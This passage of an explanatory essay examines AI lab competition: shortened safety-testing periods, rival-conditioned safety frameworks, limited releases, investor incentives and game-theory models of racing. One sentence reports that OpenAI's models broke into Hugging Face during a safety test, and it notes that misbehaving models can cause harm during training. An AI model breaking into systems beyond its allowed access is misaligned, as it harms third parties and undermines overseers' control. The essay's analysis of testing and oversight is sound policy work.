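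If the *Journal* was right about AGI, OpenAI slowed down in the race to build it after losing the lead in another race. A company convinced that the first lab to reach AGI would win everything should have been very reluctant to do this. Keegan suggests that OpenAI did it because it needed ChatGPT's income to pay for about $1.4 trillion in deals.

People disagree about whether Gemini 3 changed GPT-5.2's release date. OpenAI executives told reporters it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that some business customers had been testing the model for several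 weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo.

A few days earlier, The Verge had given a different account, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and moved the date forward under pressure from competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

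Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have spent many months building GPT-5.2 and then launched it a week or two early. That would be racing, but only to a small degree. The employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, which need not mean safer, and none of these accounts mentions a safety test that OpenAI skipped. Simo told reporters that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

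By early February, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Business Today (2026). The code red lasted until March, about six weeks longer than planned. Makwana (2026), in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*, cites the journalist Alex Heath's report that the code red ended after the release of GPT-5.4. By then OpenAI was worried about more than Google. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, described the new model as a direct challenge to Anthropic.

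OpenAI did not resume everything it had put aside. Simo told employees that the company could not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Within days, OpenAI announced it would shut down Sora. Axios's *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the decision to the demand for computing and a possible stock market listing, so competition was only part of the reason.

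A code red may also be less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares one whenever it wants people to focus on a single topic. Kahn and colleagues report that earlier code reds dealt with DeepSeek and with Anthropic's Claude.

Kahn and colleagues infer that famous defeats, such as Microsoft's destruction of the browser company Netscape, were "surely contributing" to Altman's urgency, though Altman didn't tell them this. Their better example of a learned business practice is Facebook's "lockdowns", periods of very long hours that Zuckerberg ordered when Google launched a rival social network. Facebook won, and other companies could copy the method without having read Thiel or Hoffman.

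### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety-testing its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, whereas some testers had only days with o3, a more capable model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

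The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes two more of the newspaper's criticisms. OpenAI had promised to look for dangerous uses by giving models extra training, for example in biology, and then checking what they could do, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes tested unfinished versions of models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

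OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the ones it released, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is plausible for routine test questions, but automation helps much less when a tester sees something strange and has to invent a new experiment.

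*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives some idea of how long outside testers have had to examine new models before release. It collects figures from reports that labs and testers publish. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do on its own, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time before release |
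|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
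| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures are tentative because Claude did the research for miclchen, who checked only some of the results, and many labs never disclose how long testers had. Testers also do different work, so the periods aren't fully comparable. But most are well below the 20 business days listed as appropriate for most serious risks in the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

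The figures don't show a steady decline. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview, which came out almost a year earlier. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI either. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, gave the shortest time in the table. Apollo Research, another outside tester, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. In that case, the short test period clearly left the public with less information.

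It is harder to show that competition is the cause. Labs now release smaller updates much more often, and a tester who has just spent three weeks on GPT-5 may need less time for GPT-5.1. Total testing in a year could therefore rise even as the time for each model falls. But labs may release so often partly because their rivals do. The table can't show whether testers get less time when a rival is about to launch.

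Testers are still complaining, and some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they had days with a model where they used to have weeks. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames the fact that testing is voluntary. Companies don't have to let testers in, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Even a lab with no competitors could therefore give testers too little time.

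*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that shows why lost testing time matters. It assumes that testers judge an AI system by the most dangerous thing they catch it doing, so they may underestimate the danger but will never overestimate it. If testing is equally sensitive at every level of danger, the probability of underestimating by at least *d* is *e*<sup>−*rd*</sup>, where *r* is the sensitivity. When *rd* is 2, this probability is about 14%. If a shorter schedule halves the sensitivity, the probability for the same *d* rises to about 37%.

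Bova and colleagues identify competition between labs as one cause of weak testing. Competition can stop testers from building up the resources they need, or stop a lab from acting on what the testers find. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much competition reduces testing at any lab.

Even a long test before launch would miss some of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal testing. Some testers therefore want access much earlier. A lab that rushes its internal research could increase this danger even if it doesn't shorten its pre-launch tests.

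### Promises not to race

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, still quoted it as OpenAI's policy.

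When Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI tried to catch up rather than help. This did not break its promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, has good values and cares enough about safety, because a better chatbot is not AGI. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival meets those conditions. Sutskever's 2017 email about a possible "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis suggests how easily a lab can decide that a rival doesn't meet them.

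Keeping the promise could also raise antitrust problems. Felstead explains that worries about antitrust law can deter labs from working together on safety, even where those worries are unfounded. An agreement by one large company to stop competing with another is much more likely to draw the authorities' attention than a shared safety test is.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

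A month later, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising document. In it, the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. This is one of the clearest statements of "be first or lose" from any lab, although a company raising money has a reason to tell investors that a lead will last.

The two statements can be consistent. Someone who fears a permanent winner may want a careful lab to be that winner, and may also want everyone to move more slowly. But that person will find it hard to stay behind for long. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests, and by late 2026 it shared the lead with OpenAI. Anthropic had never made a binding promise to stay behind, and it had argued from the start that some safety research requires the most capable models. Still, a reader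 of the 2023 statement would probably have expected more restraint.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for serious dangers and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says these frameworks are voluntary and differ in important ways, such as how often a lab must test and whether it would pause development or delete a dangerous model. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all address what rivals do.

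Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a more ordinary exception, for when another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the total danger, but it would have to admit how large that danger was and press the American government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

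In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might adopt them only if others adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the competitor. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) covered the update mainly because the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

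There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to give the same help, and may lose customers to the first. OpenAI's conditions also make its clause harder to abuse, since the public would at least learn that the company had used it.

Each lab measures its own risk against a starting point that other labs can move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the likely result a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model is only 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. Every lab can truthfully call the increase small, but after ten such releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. British nuclear regulators avoid this by using fixed limits that don't depend on the risk at other plants. They consider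 a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable.

These clauses also increase the hazard externality. A careless lab already endangers people with its own model, and the clauses allow more careful labs to lower their standards in response.

Labs may not need the clauses to move faster, because some of the other rules are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% for how often it tests, because its framework set no fixed interval between tests, in either time or training compute. A lab with such a framework can test less often when a rival is close without breaking any rule.

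### Releases that labs delayed or limited

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Amodei and others object that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Labs have delayed releases several times, which is a milder form of restraint.

The early cases support the objection. Google withheld LaMDA from the public and Anthropic withheld Claude, and OpenAI then made ChatGPT the best-known chatbot in the world. Nobody can know how a public LaMDA would have done in early 2022, and Google had business reasons for caution as well as ethical ones. But executives at Google and Anthropic very likely concluded that waiting had put them at a competitive disadvantage.

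Later delays seem to have hurt labs much less. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, the second time to run more safety tests. The model came out in August, and the wait did OpenAI no obvious harm. Labs have especially good reason to delay an open-weight release, because they can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. It delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Competition may also have helped to stop it by pushing OpenAI toward more profitable work. Makwana reports that OpenAI put the feature off to work on other improvements to ChatGPT.

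The most important case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided the model was too good at hacking for a general release and gave it only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software first. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to explain why this kind of limited release can work. In the game, a lab decides when to give its model to a defender and an attacker. The defender benefits from having the better model for a while, but not from getting the same model at the same time as the attacker, because attack then improves as much as defense. In the paper's calculations, a limited release remained the lab's best choice across a range of assumptions and made attacks less frequent. But the estimates of each model's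 capabilities came from a panel of language models, so the exact results deserve little weight.

Anthropic must have given up some sales by restricting Mythos for two months, but there is little sign of lasting damage. The slower growth that Mowshowitz connects with weaker models came in the third quarter, after the general release. The restriction also gave Anthropic a lot of publicity for having a model too powerful to sell. Limiting a release also does not have to slow a lab in the race to automate AI research.

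It was easier for Anthropic to wait partly because no competitor was selling a model with the same hacking skills. If a competitor had been about to sell one, Anthropic would have lost more customers by waiting and protected fewer people, because attackers could soon have used the competitor's model instead.

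## How investors reward the promise of being first

A lab that holds back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives up sales and may have to explain this to its investors. Investors' patience depends partly on how they make money. Venture capital funds, which have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, make most of their money from very few companies, so they are unusually receptive to the claim that one lab will win.

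### One winner in twenty

A venture fund buys stakes in young companies and expects most of them to fail. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies, $1 billion in all, and 19 of them return nothing. For the fund to triple its money, the last company must return $3 billion, or 60 times the stake. Tripling over ten years is a return of less than 12% a year, only a little better than American shares have averaged over the long run.

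If the $50 million bought a tenth of the company, the company was worth $500 million at the time and has to reach $30 billion for the fund to get the $3 billion it needs. The company will probably sell more shares along the way, which shrinks the fund's portion. If the fund ends up with a twentieth, the company has to reach $60 billion. A decent business that only doubles in value returns at most $100 million, a thirtieth of what the fund needs.

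This arithmetic makes a fund more willing to gamble than a founder should be. A cautious plan might give a company a 3% chance of returning 60 times the stake, a 50% chance of doubling it and a 47% chance of returning nothing, for an average return of 2.8 times the stake. A reckless plan with a 5% chance of returning 60 times the stake and a 95% chance of returning nothing averages 3 times. The fund does slightly better on average if all its companies choose the reckless plan, even though about twice as many fail.

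Invented odds can make recklessness look good. In this example, recklessness works only because it raises the chance of an enormous success, and Lee and Kim's results give little reason to expect early scaling to do that.

The fund's loss also stops at $50 million, even if the company does great damage before it closes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Share prices don't account well for the worst case either. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who agreed with him would have no financial reason to choose another company's shares over Anthropic's, since neither would be worth anything after such a disaster.

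### What a tenfold return on Anthropic would require

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. An investor who buys at that price and hopes to make ten times their money needs the company to be worth $15 trillion. At 25 times annual profit, a fairly normal valuation for a large, successful company, Anthropic would have to make a profit of $600 billion a year.

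That profit is almost nine times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. It is also nearly twice the annual revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, at the rate of the quarter to April 2026, when Nvidia took in $82 billion (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Even if investors paid 40 times profit, Anthropic would need to earn a profit of $375 billion a year.

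If five labs do equally well, together they would need $3 trillion of profit a year, comparable to what all American companies earn today. If one lab takes 70% of the profit, the whole industry needs to earn only about $860 billion for that lab to reach its target. An investor who wants a tenfold return will therefore find it much easier to believe in a single winner. To believe in five, the investor would have to expect AI to do so much of the world's work that there is enough profit for all of them, and explain why competing labs would keep that profit instead of passing it on to customers as lower prices.

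But the valuation alone doesn't prove that investors expect a single winner. A pension fund content with 10% a year for ten years needs Anthropic to reach about $3.9 trillion, which means a profit of around $156 billion at the same multiple. Several labs could conceivably each earn that. A pension fund also doesn't need one investment to make up for 19 failures, so the venture arithmetic was more relevant when the labs were small.

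The required profit rises with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the sale price on their first day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anyone who bought then hoping for a tenfold return was counting on annual profits of at least $800 billion.

### Capital as a moat

Investors can also try to make their own prediction come true by giving a company far more money than its rivals have. The company can then sell below cost until rivals give up, or spend more on equipment than they can match. This works only if rivals can't raise similar amounts and new ones don't appear later. A company that loses $2 billion driving out a competitor has to recover the loss by raising prices, which would attract new competitors.

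In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) argues that AI is repeating what happened in ride-hailing. He calls blitzscaling a "dark pattern" and compares it to central planning, because founders compete for the richest investors instead of for customers. A few investors then choose the winner before anyone has time to try different products and prices. He points out that Google raised only $36 million in venture capital on its way to dominating search.

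O'Reilly's main example is Sidecar, which he credits with the idea of matching drivers and passengers by GPS. Sidecar couldn't raise enough money to compete, and Uber and Lyft took the market by subsidizing rides. They then became profitable only by raising prices sharply. O'Reilly thinks passengers ended up with a duopoly that charges at least as much as the old taxis did.

Uber therefore did get something lasting for its money, although it didn't make its first annual operating profit until 2023. It didn't get a monopoly, since Lyft survived. In China, where its rival Didi could also raise billions, Uber gave up and sold its business there to Didi in 2016. O'Reilly also leaves out what passengers gained while investors were paying for part of every trip.

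WeWork got much less for its money. It took long leases on offices and rented out desks for short periods, which gave it a lot of floor space, but customers could move if they found a cheaper desk nearby. Investors valued the company at $47 billion in January 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

The comparison with Uber fails most clearly in how the money is spent. O'Reilly himself approves of large investments in research and factories, such as those of Tesla and SpaceX, and AI labs spend heavily on research and computing. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving its models to customers, who paid it $16.28 billion. On these figures, it was not selling at a loss to win customers. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development.

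OpenAI is somewhat more like Uber, because it lets people use ChatGPT for free. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). But a good part of that spending presumably went on developing new models.

Capital also gives little protection against companies that already have a lot of it. The cost of frontier AI would keep out a startup like Sidecar, but not Google or Meta. O'Reilly answers that the giants are buying into the labs, and cites Max von Thun's comparison of such partnerships to Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. His worry looks reasonable given Anthropic's share sale, in which seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Google is now Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor. But the partners'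 shares carry no votes, and Google has kept building its own models, whereas WhatsApp stopped competing with Facebook.

Lawsuits may give rich labs another advantage. O'Reilly mentions reports that OpenAI trained its models on pirated copyrighted work. He and his colleague Mike Loukides expect that if large labs settle such cases by paying for the material, start-ups won't be able to afford the same terms. Such settlements could plausibly protect rich labs from competition, even if those labs sell nothing below cost.

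DeepSeek cast doubt on how much money a competitor needs. It reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training of the model underlying R1, released in January 2025, and a later account put the cost of one further stage at about $294,000. Taboga contrasts this with the Stanford AI Index's estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. The figures for DeepSeek omit earlier research and failed experiments, and some analysts doubt the figures themselves. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a lab with much less money than OpenAI had come close to OpenAI's best public model.

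O'Reilly suspected in 2024 that the leading labs might satisfy their investors only by crushing all competition. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million despite having strong rivals. But an investor hoping for a tenfold return needs the company to make about 150 times that every quarter, so O'Reilly may still be right about investors' expectations. He has a stake in the question, since his company sells AI services based on its own books and would benefit from a market with room for smaller models.

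### The fear of spending too little

Meta and Google can pay for AI from their existing profits, so they don't need to promise anyone a sixtyfold return. Zuckerberg's reason for spending quickly is that it would be worse to spend too little and be late to superintelligence than to waste money on AI that disappoints.

Suppose *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, *C* is what a company wastes if it spends and AI disappoints, and *L* is what it loses by being late if AI succeeds. Spending is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *C* is $200 billion and *L* is $2 trillion, the company should spend if it thinks AI has more than about a 9% chance of success, even if it expects to waste the money.

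The result depends heavily on *L*, the part of AI's total value that a company would permanently lose by being late. If the company could start two years later and still obtain 90% of the $2 trillion, *L* would fall to $200 billion and the required probability would rise to 50%. Zuckerberg therefore assumes much of what the doctrine of being first is supposed to establish.

Google is a partial counterexample. It was late with a chatbot in 2022, but three years later it alarmed OpenAI with Gemini 3. Google had invested in AI research and its own chips for many years, so it was behind on products more than on the underlying technology. A company without those investments might have found it much harder to catch up.

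Companies that order computing late pay more for it. Anthropic said that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This is a reason to order early, but paying more is a much smaller loss than being shut out of the market, and only the larger loss would justify spending at almost any odds.

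*C* also varies from company to company. If AI disappoints, Meta can use some of its spare computers to choose advertisements, and it will still have Facebook and Instagram. A lab with no other business could go bankrupt, so overspending may be the worse error for it, even though it has more reason than Meta to fear falling behind. The comparison leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, so a lab could weigh the two errors correctly and still move faster than is good for everyone else.

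### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The company mostly blamed the cost of short-term computing, though the expenses also included $2 billion of noncash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

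Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As investors' enthusiasm raised the value of the shares, the notes became more valuable too, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

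On November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would take in that year if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level. The total due through 2030 is $451.6 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027.

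Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. At the end of June, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. WeWork also had long obligations and short-term customers, though on a much smaller scale. Anthropic is in a healthier position, since by its own account it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. It is also offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

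Fixed costs make it expensive to slow down. Imagine a lab with $100 billion of annual revenue, $80 billion of computing costs and $10 billion of other costs, for a profit of $10 billion. It delays a model to run more safety tests, and revenue is 15% lower. The lab would still make $7 billion if it could cut its computing costs by 15% too, but it would lose $5 billion if it had to pay the full $80 billion. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

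Anthropic could withstand a bad quarter despite these commitments. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and was due to receive about $105 billion more from its share sale and partners. Together, these would cover roughly two and a half years of the commitments without any revenue, excluding salaries and other costs. Anthropic therefore has enough money to delay a model for a few months. The pressure is stronger over several years, because only large and growing sales can cover its costs for that long.

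A lab could also use more of the computers it has promised to pay for on safety research, or rent them out if its contracts allow it. Renting them out should be easy while computing is scarce, but if every lab slowed down together, many would have spare computers at once and rents would fall. These commitments could therefore make a joint slowdown harder to accept, which is awkward for Anthropic because it will take further steps only if the whole industry slows down.

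Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. Like most companies, it warns about competition, and it specifically warns that it might have to lower its prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over its research, investors have a reason to want speed even if no ordinary product could earn monopoly profits. However, companies have a legal incentive to describe their risks in strong terms.

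OpenAI has published nothing comparable. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which lets it keep its accounts private until closer to the sale. Outsiders can't tell how much of its spending is fixed, or whether it could afford to slow down.

### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If investors value a lab for being ahead, its shares should fall when a rival catches up. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compared two releases of open-weight models close to the frontier by Chinese labs: DeepSeek's R1 on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. For each, Taboga measured the change in closing prices from the first to the last day of a short period. The period for R1 starts four days after its release because investors took some time to react.

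| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | No data | −1.8% |

The American market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies suffered. R1 cost users about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected, and sold Nvidia. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so investors learned little from it about the demand for chips. But K3 added another supplier of very good models, and shares in other Chinese labs fell furthest.

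The fall in Zhipu's share price is the best evidence here that investors reward being in front. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 came out. Within two days, it lost that position and more than a third of its value. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build open-weight models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. Executives at a lab like Zhipu therefore have a reason to fear the next release that doesn't depend on business doctrine.

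The American labs' valuations fell much less. If investors had valued these labs mainly because they thought nobody could catch up, a Chinese model this close to the frontier should have worried them more. Taboga thinks the large American companies are protected by assets such as distribution and customers' trust, which don't disappear when a rival publishes a good model. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares at the time, so the figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be too thin for the prices to be reliable.

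Taboga doesn't claim that the new models caused these changes. The choice of dates is partly a matter of judgement, and both periods fell when many companies were reporting results. In July 2026 investors were also selling chip shares for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga didn't adjust for these effects. They can't easily explain a 35% fall in one company when the wider market lost 1.5%, though news about Zhipu itself might.

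Investors can also be wrong about what a new model means. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheap models had not reduced demand for its chips, because people used much more AI once it cost less.

Within days of the release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A high multiple is normal for a small, fast-growing company, but it also shows how much one strong model can be worth to a lab seeking money. Moonshot then had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them.

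### Investors pull back

Technology shares fell sharply around November 5, 2026, as investors began to fear an early end to the boom in building data centers, according to Fortune. Fortune also mentions a public backlash against data centers and a change of leadership at Nvidia.

In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it was asking for no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It also postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

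Yet Anthropic sold its shares only two weeks after the November 5 fall, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had originally suggested. Investors may have become choosier and put their money into whichever lab they thought was ahead. In that case, the sell-off would have made leading more valuable. Or they may have preferred a company whose accounts they could read and whose operations were close to breaking even. Two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

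Cautious investors may not make labs more careful. With less money available, labs and their suppliers would build fewer data centers, which should slow the development of larger models. But a lab that has already signed long contracts still has to pay for them. If it can't raise the money from investors, it has to get more from customers, and it may release its next model sooner to do so.

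## How belief in a winner's prize sets the speed of a race

A lab with large computing bills has to hurry, whatever its leaders think about being first. Their estimate of the prize for winning adds a separate pressure. Game theory can show roughly how that pressure works, and whether one lab's exaggerated hopes would make more realistic labs hurry too.

### A contest between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth *V*. Lab 1 puts in effort *x*₁ and lab 2 puts in *x*₂, and each unit of effort costs 1. Lab 1 wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so if lab 1 makes three-quarters of the total effort, it has a 75% chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how people compete for political favors.

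Lab 1's expected profit is *Vx*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁. It should keep adding effort until one more unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when *Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1. Lab 2 faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped. If both put the same value on the prize, they make the same effort *x*, and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so *x* = *V*/4.

If the prize is worth 40 and both labs know it, each spends 10, wins half the time and earns 10 on average. If both instead believe the prize is worth 100, each spends 25. The prize is still worth only 40, so each collects 20 on average and loses 5. The labs may not learn from experience, because whichever one wins makes a profit of 15 and can easily conclude that it was right.

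If only one lab believes in the prize of 100, it spends about 20.4. The realist, who still values the prize at 40, drops to about 8.2, because another unit of effort adds less to its chance of winning when its rival spends that much. Total spending still rises from 20 to 28.6, so one lab's false belief is enough to speed up the race.

The believer overpays and earns about 8.2 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned if both labs had been realistic. But the realist earns only 3.3. An investor comparing the two labs would probably prefer the believer.

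### When one believer makes others hurry

The realist would speed up instead if the payoffs were somewhat different. For instance, it might take its rival's spending as a sign that the rival knows more about the prize. If this raises the realist's own estimate of the prize from 40 to anything above about 46, it will spend more than 10. That is a small revision for a lab that has seen a well-informed competitor more than double its budget.

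A lab's response also depends on whether it is ahead. In this contest, a lab increases its effort when its rival does, as long as it remains more likely to win. Suppose a newcomer pays 4 for each unit of effort because it lacks the computers and staff of an established lab, which still pays 1. If both value the prize at 40, the newcomer makes 1.6 units of effort and the established lab 6.4. If the newcomer comes to value the prize at 100, it makes 5.9 units, and the established lab increases its effort to 9.5 even though it still values the prize at 40. Google's response to ChatGPT looks more like the established lab's response here than like that of the realist who eases off.

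A lab will also try to keep up if each extra month behind hurts it more than the last, perhaps because customers start to leave only when the gap becomes obvious. A fixed penalty for coming second acts like a bigger prize for winning, so both labs work harder from the start, but a realist would still ease off against a believer.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second claim is plausible for AI, but the simple contest shows that it needs an argument about payoffs and doesn't follow from competition alone.

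### From patents to catastrophes

Economists began to model races of this kind in the late 1970s, when Glenn Loury and others studied companies competing for a patent. A patent suits the theory well because the law gives the whole prize to one company. In later models, companies could watch each other's progress, and economists examined when a laggard would give up or leap ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in these models, research does not create a danger that all the competitors share.

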